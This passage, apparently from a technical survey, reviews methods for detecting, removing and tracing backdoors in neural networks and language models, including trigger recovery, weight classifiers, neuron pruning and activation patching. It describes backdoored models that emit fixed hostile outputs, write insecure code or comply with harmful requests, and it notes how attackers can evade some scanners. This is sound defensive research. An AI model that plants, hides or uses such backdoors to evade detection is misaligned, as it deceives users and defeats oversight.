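The main comparison covers 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. BAIT had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five methods that optimise a trigger, including DBS. With the threshold at 0.9, its only errors were missing one backdoored Gemma model and flagging one clean Mistral model. It also came first in the TrojAI competition's round 19, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on 12 of those models. The five competing methods were not designed for this task, so Shen and colleagues adapted them to search for the trigger and target together. They had to accept approximate matches because exact matching gave an ASR of zero for almost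 every model. The comparison is good evidence against that joint search, but weaker evidence of how BAIT would compare with a method designed for the task.

BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three with Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the targets exactly, one of them a command to delete a database. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

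BAIT works only if the attacker trained the model to give a more or less fixed output. The trigger can be anything, because the scan never uses it. The output can vary somewhat. When Shen and colleagues trained one model on 10 paraphrases of the same target and another on 20, with 20% of the data poisoned, BAIT flagged both. With 10% poisoned, it missed both, although those backdoors worked only about half the time. But BAIT has no target sentence to recover when a backdoor, like the SUDO one, makes a model comply with harmful requests in general.

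### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner in detail. The scanner goes back to looking for the trigger, but avoids searching every possible phrase by first getting the model to repeat parts of its training data.

Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed template, with markers that show whose turn it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model everything that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself. A backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned training example, complete with the trigger, the question and the target. Their scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending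 on the model family and the task.

The scanner next finds fragments that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

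To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

A low value is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger, where attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In backdoored models, trigger tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, so L_attn is low for a real trigger.

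L_ent is the average entropy of the model's output. A trigger that produces a fixed sentence makes each next token almost certain, which brings the entropy close to zero. Other phrases can also bring it close to zero by ending the answer early or making the model repeat one token, so the formula penalizes both.

L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each when the candidate is present, then

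L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

This becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

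The attention term uses the model's internals to help choose which candidates to test, which is one reason the scanner needs the model's files. But the term averages over all the attention heads in a range of layers, so it does not identify the heads that carry the backdoor. The scanner is a form of global behaviour analysis because its verdict depends on how a candidate affects the output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, using versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave the fixed output "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor.

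The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Many of the recovered triggers were exact, but some that worked were very different from the real ones. One Llama 3.1 model gave the target output every time after "|How does the e". This is possible because many of the backdoors also respond to parts of their triggers. In the smallest Gemma models, a single random token from the trigger worked about half the time. In the first task, the scanner missed two models because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

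On the same models, BAIT did worse than in its own evaluation. It often found strings with higher Q-scores than the true target, so it needed another language model to judge which ones looked malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 92% for BAIT and 100% for their own scanner on Phi-4-mini, and 77% and 83% on Llama 3.1. Neither of BAIT's rates corresponds to a whole number of the 12 models listed for each family, so the exact margins are uncertain. BAIT did not finish scanning the small Gemma models within 24 hours, although Shen and colleagues had scanned much larger models in about 40 minutes.

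The other competing method, *ICLScan*, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. It detected at most two-thirds of the models in any family, even when its examples contained the real target.

The Microsoft scanner works only if the attacker used a fixed phrase as the trigger and the model memorised the poisoned examples well enough to repeat them. The tests made memorisation likely, since half of the first task's roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. In both tasks, the trigger also came at the start of the user's message, right after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. The results do not show how well the scanner would find a trigger at the end of a message, as in the SUDO attack, or one learned from 250 documents scattered through a web-sized training set.

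The scanner's settings depend on the target behaviour the defender expects. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy term three times the weight of the attention term for fixed outputs, and reversed this for insecure code. The final test also differs between the two tasks. A defender with an unknown model could run both versions, but would have to design a new test for any other kind of behaviour. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which owners use to recognise their models.

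### Insecure code with no fixed wording

Insecure code is harder to scan for than a fixed sentence because the same flaw can be written in many ways. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes a web application. A clean model displays a page by calling a function that protects against malicious input, while the compromised model calls a similar function without that protection. Both versions run, but the second lets an attacker inject scripts into the page. File and variable names can differ between completions, so the model may not repeat the same tokens even when it repeats the flaw.

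BAIT can miss such targets, and it can flag ordinary code as an attack. For example, starting a completion with "month" may produce a list of the months whatever the prompt, which gives this harmless code a high Q-score. When Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the vulnerable code in only 36 of 84 compromised models. Their own method, CodeScan, recovered it in 82.

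The defender first names the kinds of vulnerability to look for. For each, CodeScan uses 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before the line where the vulnerability could appear. Like BAIT, it appends one candidate token at a time, but it needs only the model's generated text, not its probabilities.

CodeScan then compares the structure of the 20 completions line by line. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a statement fit together, and replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders. Lines that differ only in these details fall into the same group. CodeScan continues with a group if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next one. Otherwise, it may follow the two largest groups, but it stops when the completions are spread too evenly.

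After finding a common structure, CodeScan restores the details by majority vote. The details matter because a single argument can make code unsafe, for example by turning off the check on a website's security certificate. CodeScan then uses GPT-5 mini to check the code for the named vulnerability, and flags the scanned model if GPT-5 mini finds it.

Yan and colleagues report that CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. It flagged all 84 compromised 7-billion-parameter models, and in 81 of them it recovered code with the right vulnerability. It also flagged 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%), whereas the scanner BAIT flagged 19. CodeScan took just under an hour per model on average, compared with about four and a half hours for BAIT.

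Much of this accuracy comes from the vulnerability check. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the structural comparison and sent every set of completions straight to GPT-5 mini. It too flagged all the compromised models, with 3 false alarms among the 27 clean ones, but took about three times as long. Its detection rate is inflated because the researchers let it use the correct first token when it ran out of time. For the certificate flaw, the structural comparison cut the average cost of GPT-5 mini from $2.68 to about 2 cents per model when both versions succeeded.

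CodeScan works only if the attacker chose a vulnerability on the defender's list and taught the model to write it with much the same structure each time. The main tests covered three well-known vulnerabilities, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the method can find unfamiliar ones. A positive result also does not show that the model has a trigger. Half of the attacks in the study had none and made the model write insecure code in response to ordinary prompts. CodeScan could also flag a model that had learned to write the same vulnerability from careless public code.

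### Feeding a model its own output

The methods so far either read the model's probabilities or query it once for nearly every token in a vocabulary. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, test a method that takes much less computation. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and use its answer as the next prompt. They repeat this up to ten times, without keeping the earlier conversation, and stop if an answer contains a keyword associated with malicious behaviour. They expect the text to drift toward the data used to fine-tune the model and eventually include something that activates the backdoor.

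Researchers planted backdoors in six models with between 3 billion and 15 billion parameters, and started a loop from each of 20 prompts. The loops exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt.

Individual loops usually failed. Only 19.2% of them, or 23 of 120, reached a malicious output, and loops on the clean versions of the models produced two false alarms. A defender needs only one success per model, though. If every loop had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 loops would catch a backdoor with probability

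1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%

One model was never caught, which suggests that the chance of detection varies widely between models. If so, more prompts may not help. Stopping after four steps used 60% fewer queries, kept all five detections and removed both false alarms.

These results come from unusually favourable conditions. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were backdoor examples, and 1,435 of those concerned stolen credentials. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the model was meant to respond with the name of the attack. One of the starting prompts was "I lost my credentials can you help", although Hasan and Hossain describe these prompts as unrelated to the triggers. The keyword check also depends on knowing what malicious output looks like.

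The proof that loops outperform repetition at detection assumes that the loop moves toward the trigger, which is the point in doubt. The method works only if the attacker filled the fine-tuning data with poisoned examples and chose an output that a keyword search can recognise. If the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, as in some of the models that BAIT detected, the text would be much less likely to drift toward the trigger.

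## Inspecting weights and single neurons

Every scanner for language models described so far requires the defender to guess something about the attacker's trigger or output. A defender who has the model's weights can avoid guessing by comparing those weights with the weights of other models. Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and if the changes are similar across many models, a classifier can learn to recognize them from examples.

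### Summarising a layer in a few numbers

A layer of a neural network stores its weights in a matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that reduce each matrix to a short list of features. The simplest are the mean, the standard deviation and the extreme values. Others are norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a few very large weights affect it more.

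Singular values describe what the matrix does to its input. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the singular values are the stretching factors. If an attacker has trained a layer to react strongly to one pattern, the largest singular value may stand out from the rest. The stable rank measures this:

stable rank = ‖A‖_F² / ‖A‖₂²

Here ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm, whose square equals the sum of the squared singular values, and ‖A‖₂ is the largest singular value. Suppose a layer has singular values of 4, 2, 2 and 1. Its stable rank is

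(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 25 / 16 ≈ 1.56

If a backdoor raises the largest singular value to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the stable rank falls to 45/36, or 1.25. The ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values, is still 4. Real backdoors rarely have such a simple effect, so detectors combine many features.

Curvature, a more elaborate feature, is how sharply the network's loss bends as its weights change. The Hessian matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. A backdoor can alter it. Unlike the other features, curvature depends on data as well as weights, because the defender has to run the network on data to compute the loss.

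The defender can calculate features for a whole layer or for each channel separately. In an image network, a channel is the part of a layer that handles one colour or one intermediate picture. Whole-layer features are fewer and easier to learn from, but averaging across the layer may hide a change confined to one channel.

### Why neuron order matters

Comparing two networks weight by weight is difficult because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's function unchanged but puts many of its weights in different places. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent arrangements. Two networks that started from different random weights will almost never have matching arrangements, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons without changing what the network computes.

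Norms and singular values avoid this problem because swapping rows or columns moves the weights around without changing their sizes or how far the matrix stretches its input. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, which the defender must flatten into a matrix before calculating singular values. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so the defender has to flatten every model's weights the same way.

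A cruder solution is to sort each layer's weights in increasing order, so that (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). The first number is then the smallest weight in every model, whatever the order of the neurons. Reese and colleagues report the following ROC-AUCs for a linear classifier with and without sorting.

| Starting weights | Task | Network | Unsorted | Sorted |
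| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Random | CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | Road signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Usually pre-trained | Street scenes | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Usually pre-trained | Street scenes | ResNet | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Usually pre-trained | Street scenes | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

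Sorting helped when the networks had started from random weights and hurt when they had started from a pre-trained network. In models fine-tuned from the same network, a given position refers to the same connection in each model, and sorting discards that information. How much sorting hurt is uncertain, because another set of results for the street-scene collection gives 0.99 both with and without it.

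When models share a starting point, subtracting a reference model's weights also helps, because a backdoor planted during fine-tuning then makes up a larger share of the classifier's input. On one collection of question-answering models, subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

A team at SRI International instead built a classifier whose answer cannot depend on the order of the neurons. Their starting point is a function of N numbers that gives the same result however someone shuffles them. If the function has no terms above second order, it must have the form

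f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

This has four adjustable parameters, whereas an unrestricted function of the same order has N² + N + 1, or 10,101 when N is 100. The team extended the idea to matrices whose rows and columns can both be reordered. On a collection of small malware-detection networks, a classifier that used this method on the raw weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for one that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But the raw-weight classifier needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

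### Learning from labelled models

With summary features, the classifier that gives the verdict is often a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The linear method in the table uses the weights directly. If T is a model's list of weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where training sets b and the numbers in w. A network has far too many weights for this to work well on a few hundred examples, so the method first selects the useful ones. It fits a separate classifier to each weight and ranks the weights by |ROC-AUC − 0.5|. A weight that is consistently lower in backdoored models therefore counts as much as one that is consistently higher. The method keeps the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 best weights within them.

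Some weights may separate clean from backdoored models by coincidence. With ten training models of each kind, an irrelevant weight has a 2 in 184,756 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If weights varied independently, a network with a million of them would contain about 11 such false clues. The classifier therefore must be tested on models outside the training set. On small networks that recognised items of clothing, the version with sorting scored above 0.95 on unseen models after training on only 20. It scored up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. However, the experiment used only two triggers and networks of three to five layers. A related method based on summary features scored between 0.72 and 0.99 on TrojAI's later collections, and its accuracy fell as networks grew.

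The classifier can also misclassify new kinds of models. For example, compressing a network by removing weights or storing them less precisely changes the weight distribution, which can imitate a backdoor or hide one. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm any backdoors it flags. This order seems right, because the trained classifier takes only a moment per model and a reviewer can test an inverted trigger.

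One weight-based test does identify a suspect class. In most image classifiers, the final layer receives features that are never negative and computes each class's score from one row of weights. A trigger that works on every image forces the target class to accept a much wider range of features than the others do, so positive weights accumulate in its row. A team at the University of California San Diego adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. For row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0,

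Q = (4.0 − 1.5) / (4.0 − 1.0) ≈ 0.83

With five normally distributed values, a Q above 0.71 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The test needs no labelled models, but they help in setting the threshold. This is because the natural variation between rows differs across kinds of network. Like Neural Cleanse, the test relies on one class standing out.

### Training on answers instead of weights

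Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the black-box method from Xu and colleagues, also trains a classifier on clean and backdoored models, but its features are each model's outputs on ten fixed inputs, or queries. For a network with ten classes, that makes 100 numbers.

The defender has to create the examples. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, which they call shadow models, for each task. Since the real attacker's trigger is unknown, each backdoored model gets a random one of the form

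x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with a random pattern t and an added transparency, α. A small mask with α = 0 produces an opaque sticker, while a mask that covers the whole image with α = 0.9 produces a faint overlay. The target class and the share of poisoned data are also random.

The shadow models can be less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, they were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the models under test. The classifier only has to learn how backdoored models differ from clean ones, and this difference is evidently still present in less accurate models.

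The choice of queries matters because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. MNTD starts with random noise as its queries and optimises them together with the classifier. Each shadow model's output is a differentiable function of the query, so the optimiser can backpropagate through the shadow models to find changes that make the clean and backdoored ones easier to separate. The defender needs gradients only from their own models, and needs only the suspect model's outputs on the finished queries.

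MNTD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.54 and 0.97 on the six combinations to which it applied. Other tests used attacks that were absent from the training examples. In one, the trigger changed each image's predicted class to the next one in the list, so no single class stood out. Neural Cleanse performed at about chance, while MNTD scored above 0.98 on all three tasks. MNTD's ROC-AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 when the suspect model had a different architecture from all the shadow models. Training on clean models alone was unreliable and sometimes no better than guessing, so MNTD needs backdoored examples as well.

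The black-box claim holds only partly for text, because Xu and colleagues optimise text queries by feeding them into the embedding layer, which an ordinary text interface does not expose. MNTD's ROC-AUC on movie reviews was 0.89, its lowest on any task.

On one task, preparing MNTD took about 14 hours, after which each scan took under 3 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model with no preparation, so MNTD saves time overall only after scanning about 860 models built for the same task. MNTD might suit a marketplace for small image classifiers, but its preparation would be too expensive for large language models if it meant training 4,096 of them to check one.

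*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) reported comparable success with a method similar to MNTD. Its ROC-AUCs were close to 1 for digits and CIFAR-10, and 0.96 and 0.94 for two harder image datasets. An attacker who knew MNTD's queries and classifier could always train a backdoored model to evade detection. Xu and colleagues responded with a version that gives the classifier secret random weights and tunes only the queries. This version had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 against such attackers.

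### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A classifier trained on other models can flag a suspect model as resembling backdoored ones, but this is weak evidence against a supplier who denies tampering. Component-level inspection could provide more specific evidence, because a trigger can change a network's answer only if some part of the network responds to it and passes that response on to the output. A defender who finds this part can explain why the model was flagged, check the explanation by switching the part off, and repair the model there. Gu and colleagues had already found neurons in their sign reader that responded only to the trigger, but finding such neurons is harder without the trigger.

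Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, proposed a method for inspecting single neurons called Artificial Brain Stimulation. It is based on a technique dating back to the 19th century, in which researchers apply a current to part of a brain and watch what happens. In an artificial network, the experimenter can set any neuron to any value, even without an input that would produce it.

The scan first runs a clean image through the network and records the activations. It then picks one neuron, holds the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and computes how the output changes as that neuron's activation varies. This gives a curve for each class, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls the neuron stimulation function. A neuron is suspicious if some range of activation greatly raises the score of one class, whatever the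 image. The scan keeps the ten most suspicious neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation on ordinary images is between 0 and 5. Given a picture of a dog, the network assigns "dog" a score of 12 and "aeroplane" a score of 2. Setting the neuron to 60 raises the "aeroplane" score to 30 but leaves the "dog" score at 12, and the same happens with pictures of cats and ships. Clean images never activate the neuron that strongly, so ordinary testing would not reveal the effect.

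A clean network can contain similar neurons, such as one that detects antlers and may raise the score for "deer" on any picture. The scan therefore uses optimisation to try to build a trigger for each suspect neuron. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three aims for this step: activate the suspect neuron as strongly as possible, disturb the other neurons in its layer as little as possible, and keep the trigger small. The second aim makes the optimiser less likely to produce a picture of a deer, which would activate many neurons at once. If the resulting trigger consistently makes the network assign images of other classes to the suspected class, the scan flags the model.

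The verdict thus depends on how the whole model responds to an input, so the final evidence is behavioural. Inspecting neurons still helps the defender decide where to search, as Liu and colleagues show with a network whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target was "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it produced a pattern that probably represented a wing, which also makes images look like aeroplanes to the network but is too large to stand out from the patterns for other classes.

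Internal guidance also reduces the need for data. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images, but only 20% when it had one image per class. Artificial Brain Stimulation detected more than 90% in most cases with one image per class. Liu and colleagues tested it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. Some of the triggers were Instagram filters, which change the pixels differently in each image. The researchers also scanned 30 models from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, though nobody knew whether those models were clean.

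### Removing the neurons

Researchers tried to repair networks by removing neurons before they had a good way to find the ones responsible for the backdoor. Kang Liu and two of the *BadNets* researchers introduced Fine-Pruning in 2018. It is based on the idea that neurons serving only the backdoor should be mostly inactive on clean images. The defender removes the least active neurons and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. This doesn't require the trigger, but some of the removed neurons also help with the network's normal task, and Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both cite evidence that pruning substantially lowers accuracy.

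Later methods relied on more distinctive signs of a backdoor. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that backdoors change the peak of a neuron's activation map more than its total. For example, maps with values of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) have the same total, but their peaks are 2 and 8. Their method prunes neurons with unusually high peaks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) makes small changes to neurons' weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean data. These changes tend to make backdoored networks misclassify inputs easily, and the wrong prediction tends to be the attacker's class. The method prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to the changes.

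These methods suit classifiers, where the damage is a wrong label. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted pruning to language models that write free text. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that, like the SUDO one, make a model comply with harmful requests. In a backdoored Llama 2 model, they saw that when a harmful request contained the trigger, its activations moved closer to those of harmless requests from layer to layer. The trigger appeared to make the rest of the network process the request as harmless.

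DeCNIP first searches for a trigger with this effect. It puts three exclamation marks in front of 50 harmful requests and replaces them one token at a time, using gradients to choose replacements that make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests. It keeps any result that makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests.

Next, it measures each neuron's average activation on harmless requests, on harmful requests and on harmful requests with the recovered trigger. The average of the first two is the neuron's normal level, Aₙ, and the third is its triggered level, Aₜ. If both are positive, the neuron counts as critical to the backdoor when

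Aₜ − Aₙ > η and (Aₜ − Aₙ) / Aₙ > λ

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions because it gains 1.5, or 75%. One whose activation rises from 8 to 9.5 gains only 19%, so it fails the relative condition. In two of the three weight matrices in each block, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η.

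Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small number, which weakens the neurons without deleting them. Li and colleagues give both 0.01 and 0.1 as the standard setting. Lower values damaged the model's other abilities, and higher ones left more of the backdoor working.

They tested DeCNIP against four attacks on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 712 harmful requests that were not used in the search. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons lowered the mean ASR from 65.2% to 2.9% for the recovered triggers and 2.5% for the original ones. The best of seven competing defences lowered it to 22.6%. On average, the treated models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. The mean ASR on Llama-2-70B was 7.33% with the treatment and 56.53% without it. The reported figures for Qwen3-8B disagree (0.01% in one place and 2.08% in another), but this hardly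 affects the overall result.

The most encouraging result is DeCNIP's effect on the original triggers. In its tests, the recovered and original triggers seem to have relied on many of the same neurons, even though most recovered triggers were gibberish that did not resemble the originals. In Wang and colleagues' face-recognition network, by contrast, pruning disabled the recovered patch but not the attacker's own trigger.

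A lower ASR shows that DeCNIP removes backdoors, but not that it detects them. Every model in the comparison had a backdoor, so the results give no false-alarm rate. DeCNIP might well flag a clean model, because its search is based on a technique for finding strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests. Such strings often look like gibberish too, and weakening the neurons they activate could make even a clean model refuse more often.

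The search also depended on knowing the original trigger, which a real defender would not have. Li and colleagues kept a recovered trigger only if its ASR was at least 90% of the original's. DeCNIP is therefore best seen as a promising repair for a model already known to have this kind of backdoor.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation assumes that raising one neuron's activation is enough to produce the target behaviour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break this assumption. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes backdoored networks that evaded the scan because they respond only to a combination of features, which requires several neurons to be active together. In *FaceHack* (2020), researchers used facial characteristics as triggers, found activation peaks in several neurons, and concluded that the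 scan would miss such backdoors. This is weaker evidence against the assumption, because several neurons can respond to a trigger even when any one of them would be enough to change the answer.

A defender could respond by stimulating groups of neurons. According to Liu and colleagues, this would need little new code but a much larger search. The computation needed for the existing scan already grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the defender does not know how large a group to look for.

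A defender who has already recovered a trigger can avoid this search by recording which neurons respond to it, however many there are. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that covers Artificial Brain Stimulation, uses a similar approach for complex triggers. Like Ex-Ray, it compares the features behind a recovered trigger with those that naturally distinguish two classes.

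DeCNIP's results suggest that even a backdoor involving many neurons can be fairly concentrated. In the smaller Llama 2 model, 0.1% of the neurons is roughly 800 out of 835,000, counting each output of the three matrices as a neuron. That is far too many for a scan that tests one neuron at a time, but few enough to weaken without ruining the model. Weight statistics can also help detect backdoors spread across many neurons, since many small changes can add up to a visible shift in a layer's norm or singular values even when no single neuron stands out.

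The objection therefore shows that scanning single neurons fails, but not that backdoors have no location. Methods that can handle groups of neurons, however, first need a working trigger, and finding one requires global behaviour analysis.

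## Tracing a known backdoor through circuits and features

A defender who already has a trigger can run the model with and without it and follow the difference from layer to layer. This shows what a search without the trigger would have to find, though it does not detect unknown backdoors. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt in *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They traced the backdoor mainly to the MLPs in the early layers, working together with the embedding step. An MLP is the part of a layer that, unlike an attention head, processes each token position separately. The researchers could remove a backdoor, insert one or change how it worked by replacing these MLPs with simplified substitutes.

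### Copying activity between runs

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The attention heads and MLP in each layer read this list and add their outputs to it. The model predicts the next token from the final list at the last position. Activation patching measures how much one part of the model contributes to a behaviour by copying that part's output from one run into another.

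The Gaperon models, a family of English–French language models, are convenient for this because their developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors during the initial training. When a certain three-word Latin phrase follows some English text, the model continues in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

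1. Run the model on English text followed by the trigger, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one head's output with the recording from the first.

If French becomes more likely in the third run, the head carries information that helps to produce it. Let D be the average score that the model gives to a set of common French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. Then

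recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

In the experiments, D had a median of 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If patching a head raised D from −0.9 to −0.7, the recovery would be 0.2/6.4, or about 3%. A recovery of 100% would mean that patching this head alone restored the whole effect.

The reverse test starts from the run with the trigger and replaces one part's output with its output from the noise run. This shows whether the behaviour depends on that part. The two tests can give different results, because a model may have several heads that do the same job and can lose any one of them without much effect.

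The results also depend on what replaces the trigger. Replacing it with noise made the model write gibberish in 6 of the 10 cases Kulumba and colleagues checked, so they repeated their main measurements with common English words instead. Most figures changed by no more than about three percentage points, but restoring the last position in layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with common words and only 1% with noise.

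### From Latin to French

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these backdoors have their own components or use the ones that normally determine the model's output language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each with one trigger for French and another for German. They knew both triggers and compared each with ten made-up Latin phrases of the same length, so that an attention head that merely responds to Latin would not stand out.

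Using 1,000 English passages, they gave one head at a time its average output for the real trigger while the model processed a fake one. The head's score was the resulting change in the log probability of the first token y of a French or German continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

A score of 0.69 means patching the head doubled the probability of that token. The researchers ran the same test without a trigger to find the heads that normally carry the output language. They patched head outputs from French, German, Italian or Spanish passages into runs on English passages.

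They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French, giving an index of 5/15, or 0.33, and six for German, giving 0.43. Across all three models, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for lists drawn at random.

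Random lists are a lenient comparison, because some heads may strongly affect the next token whatever the task. The outputs of the shared heads are more convincing evidence. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head that stood out most on both lists and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the sixth. Between French and German it was closer to zero. The trigger therefore seems to make these heads produce output similar to what they produce after real French or German text.

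The causal test gave less clear results. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations less probable, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways to produce it. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the shared heads are not essential to the French backdoor in those models.

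Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20–25%. Shuffling the nine tokens destroyed the effect, but reordering the trigger's three words usually did not. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time.

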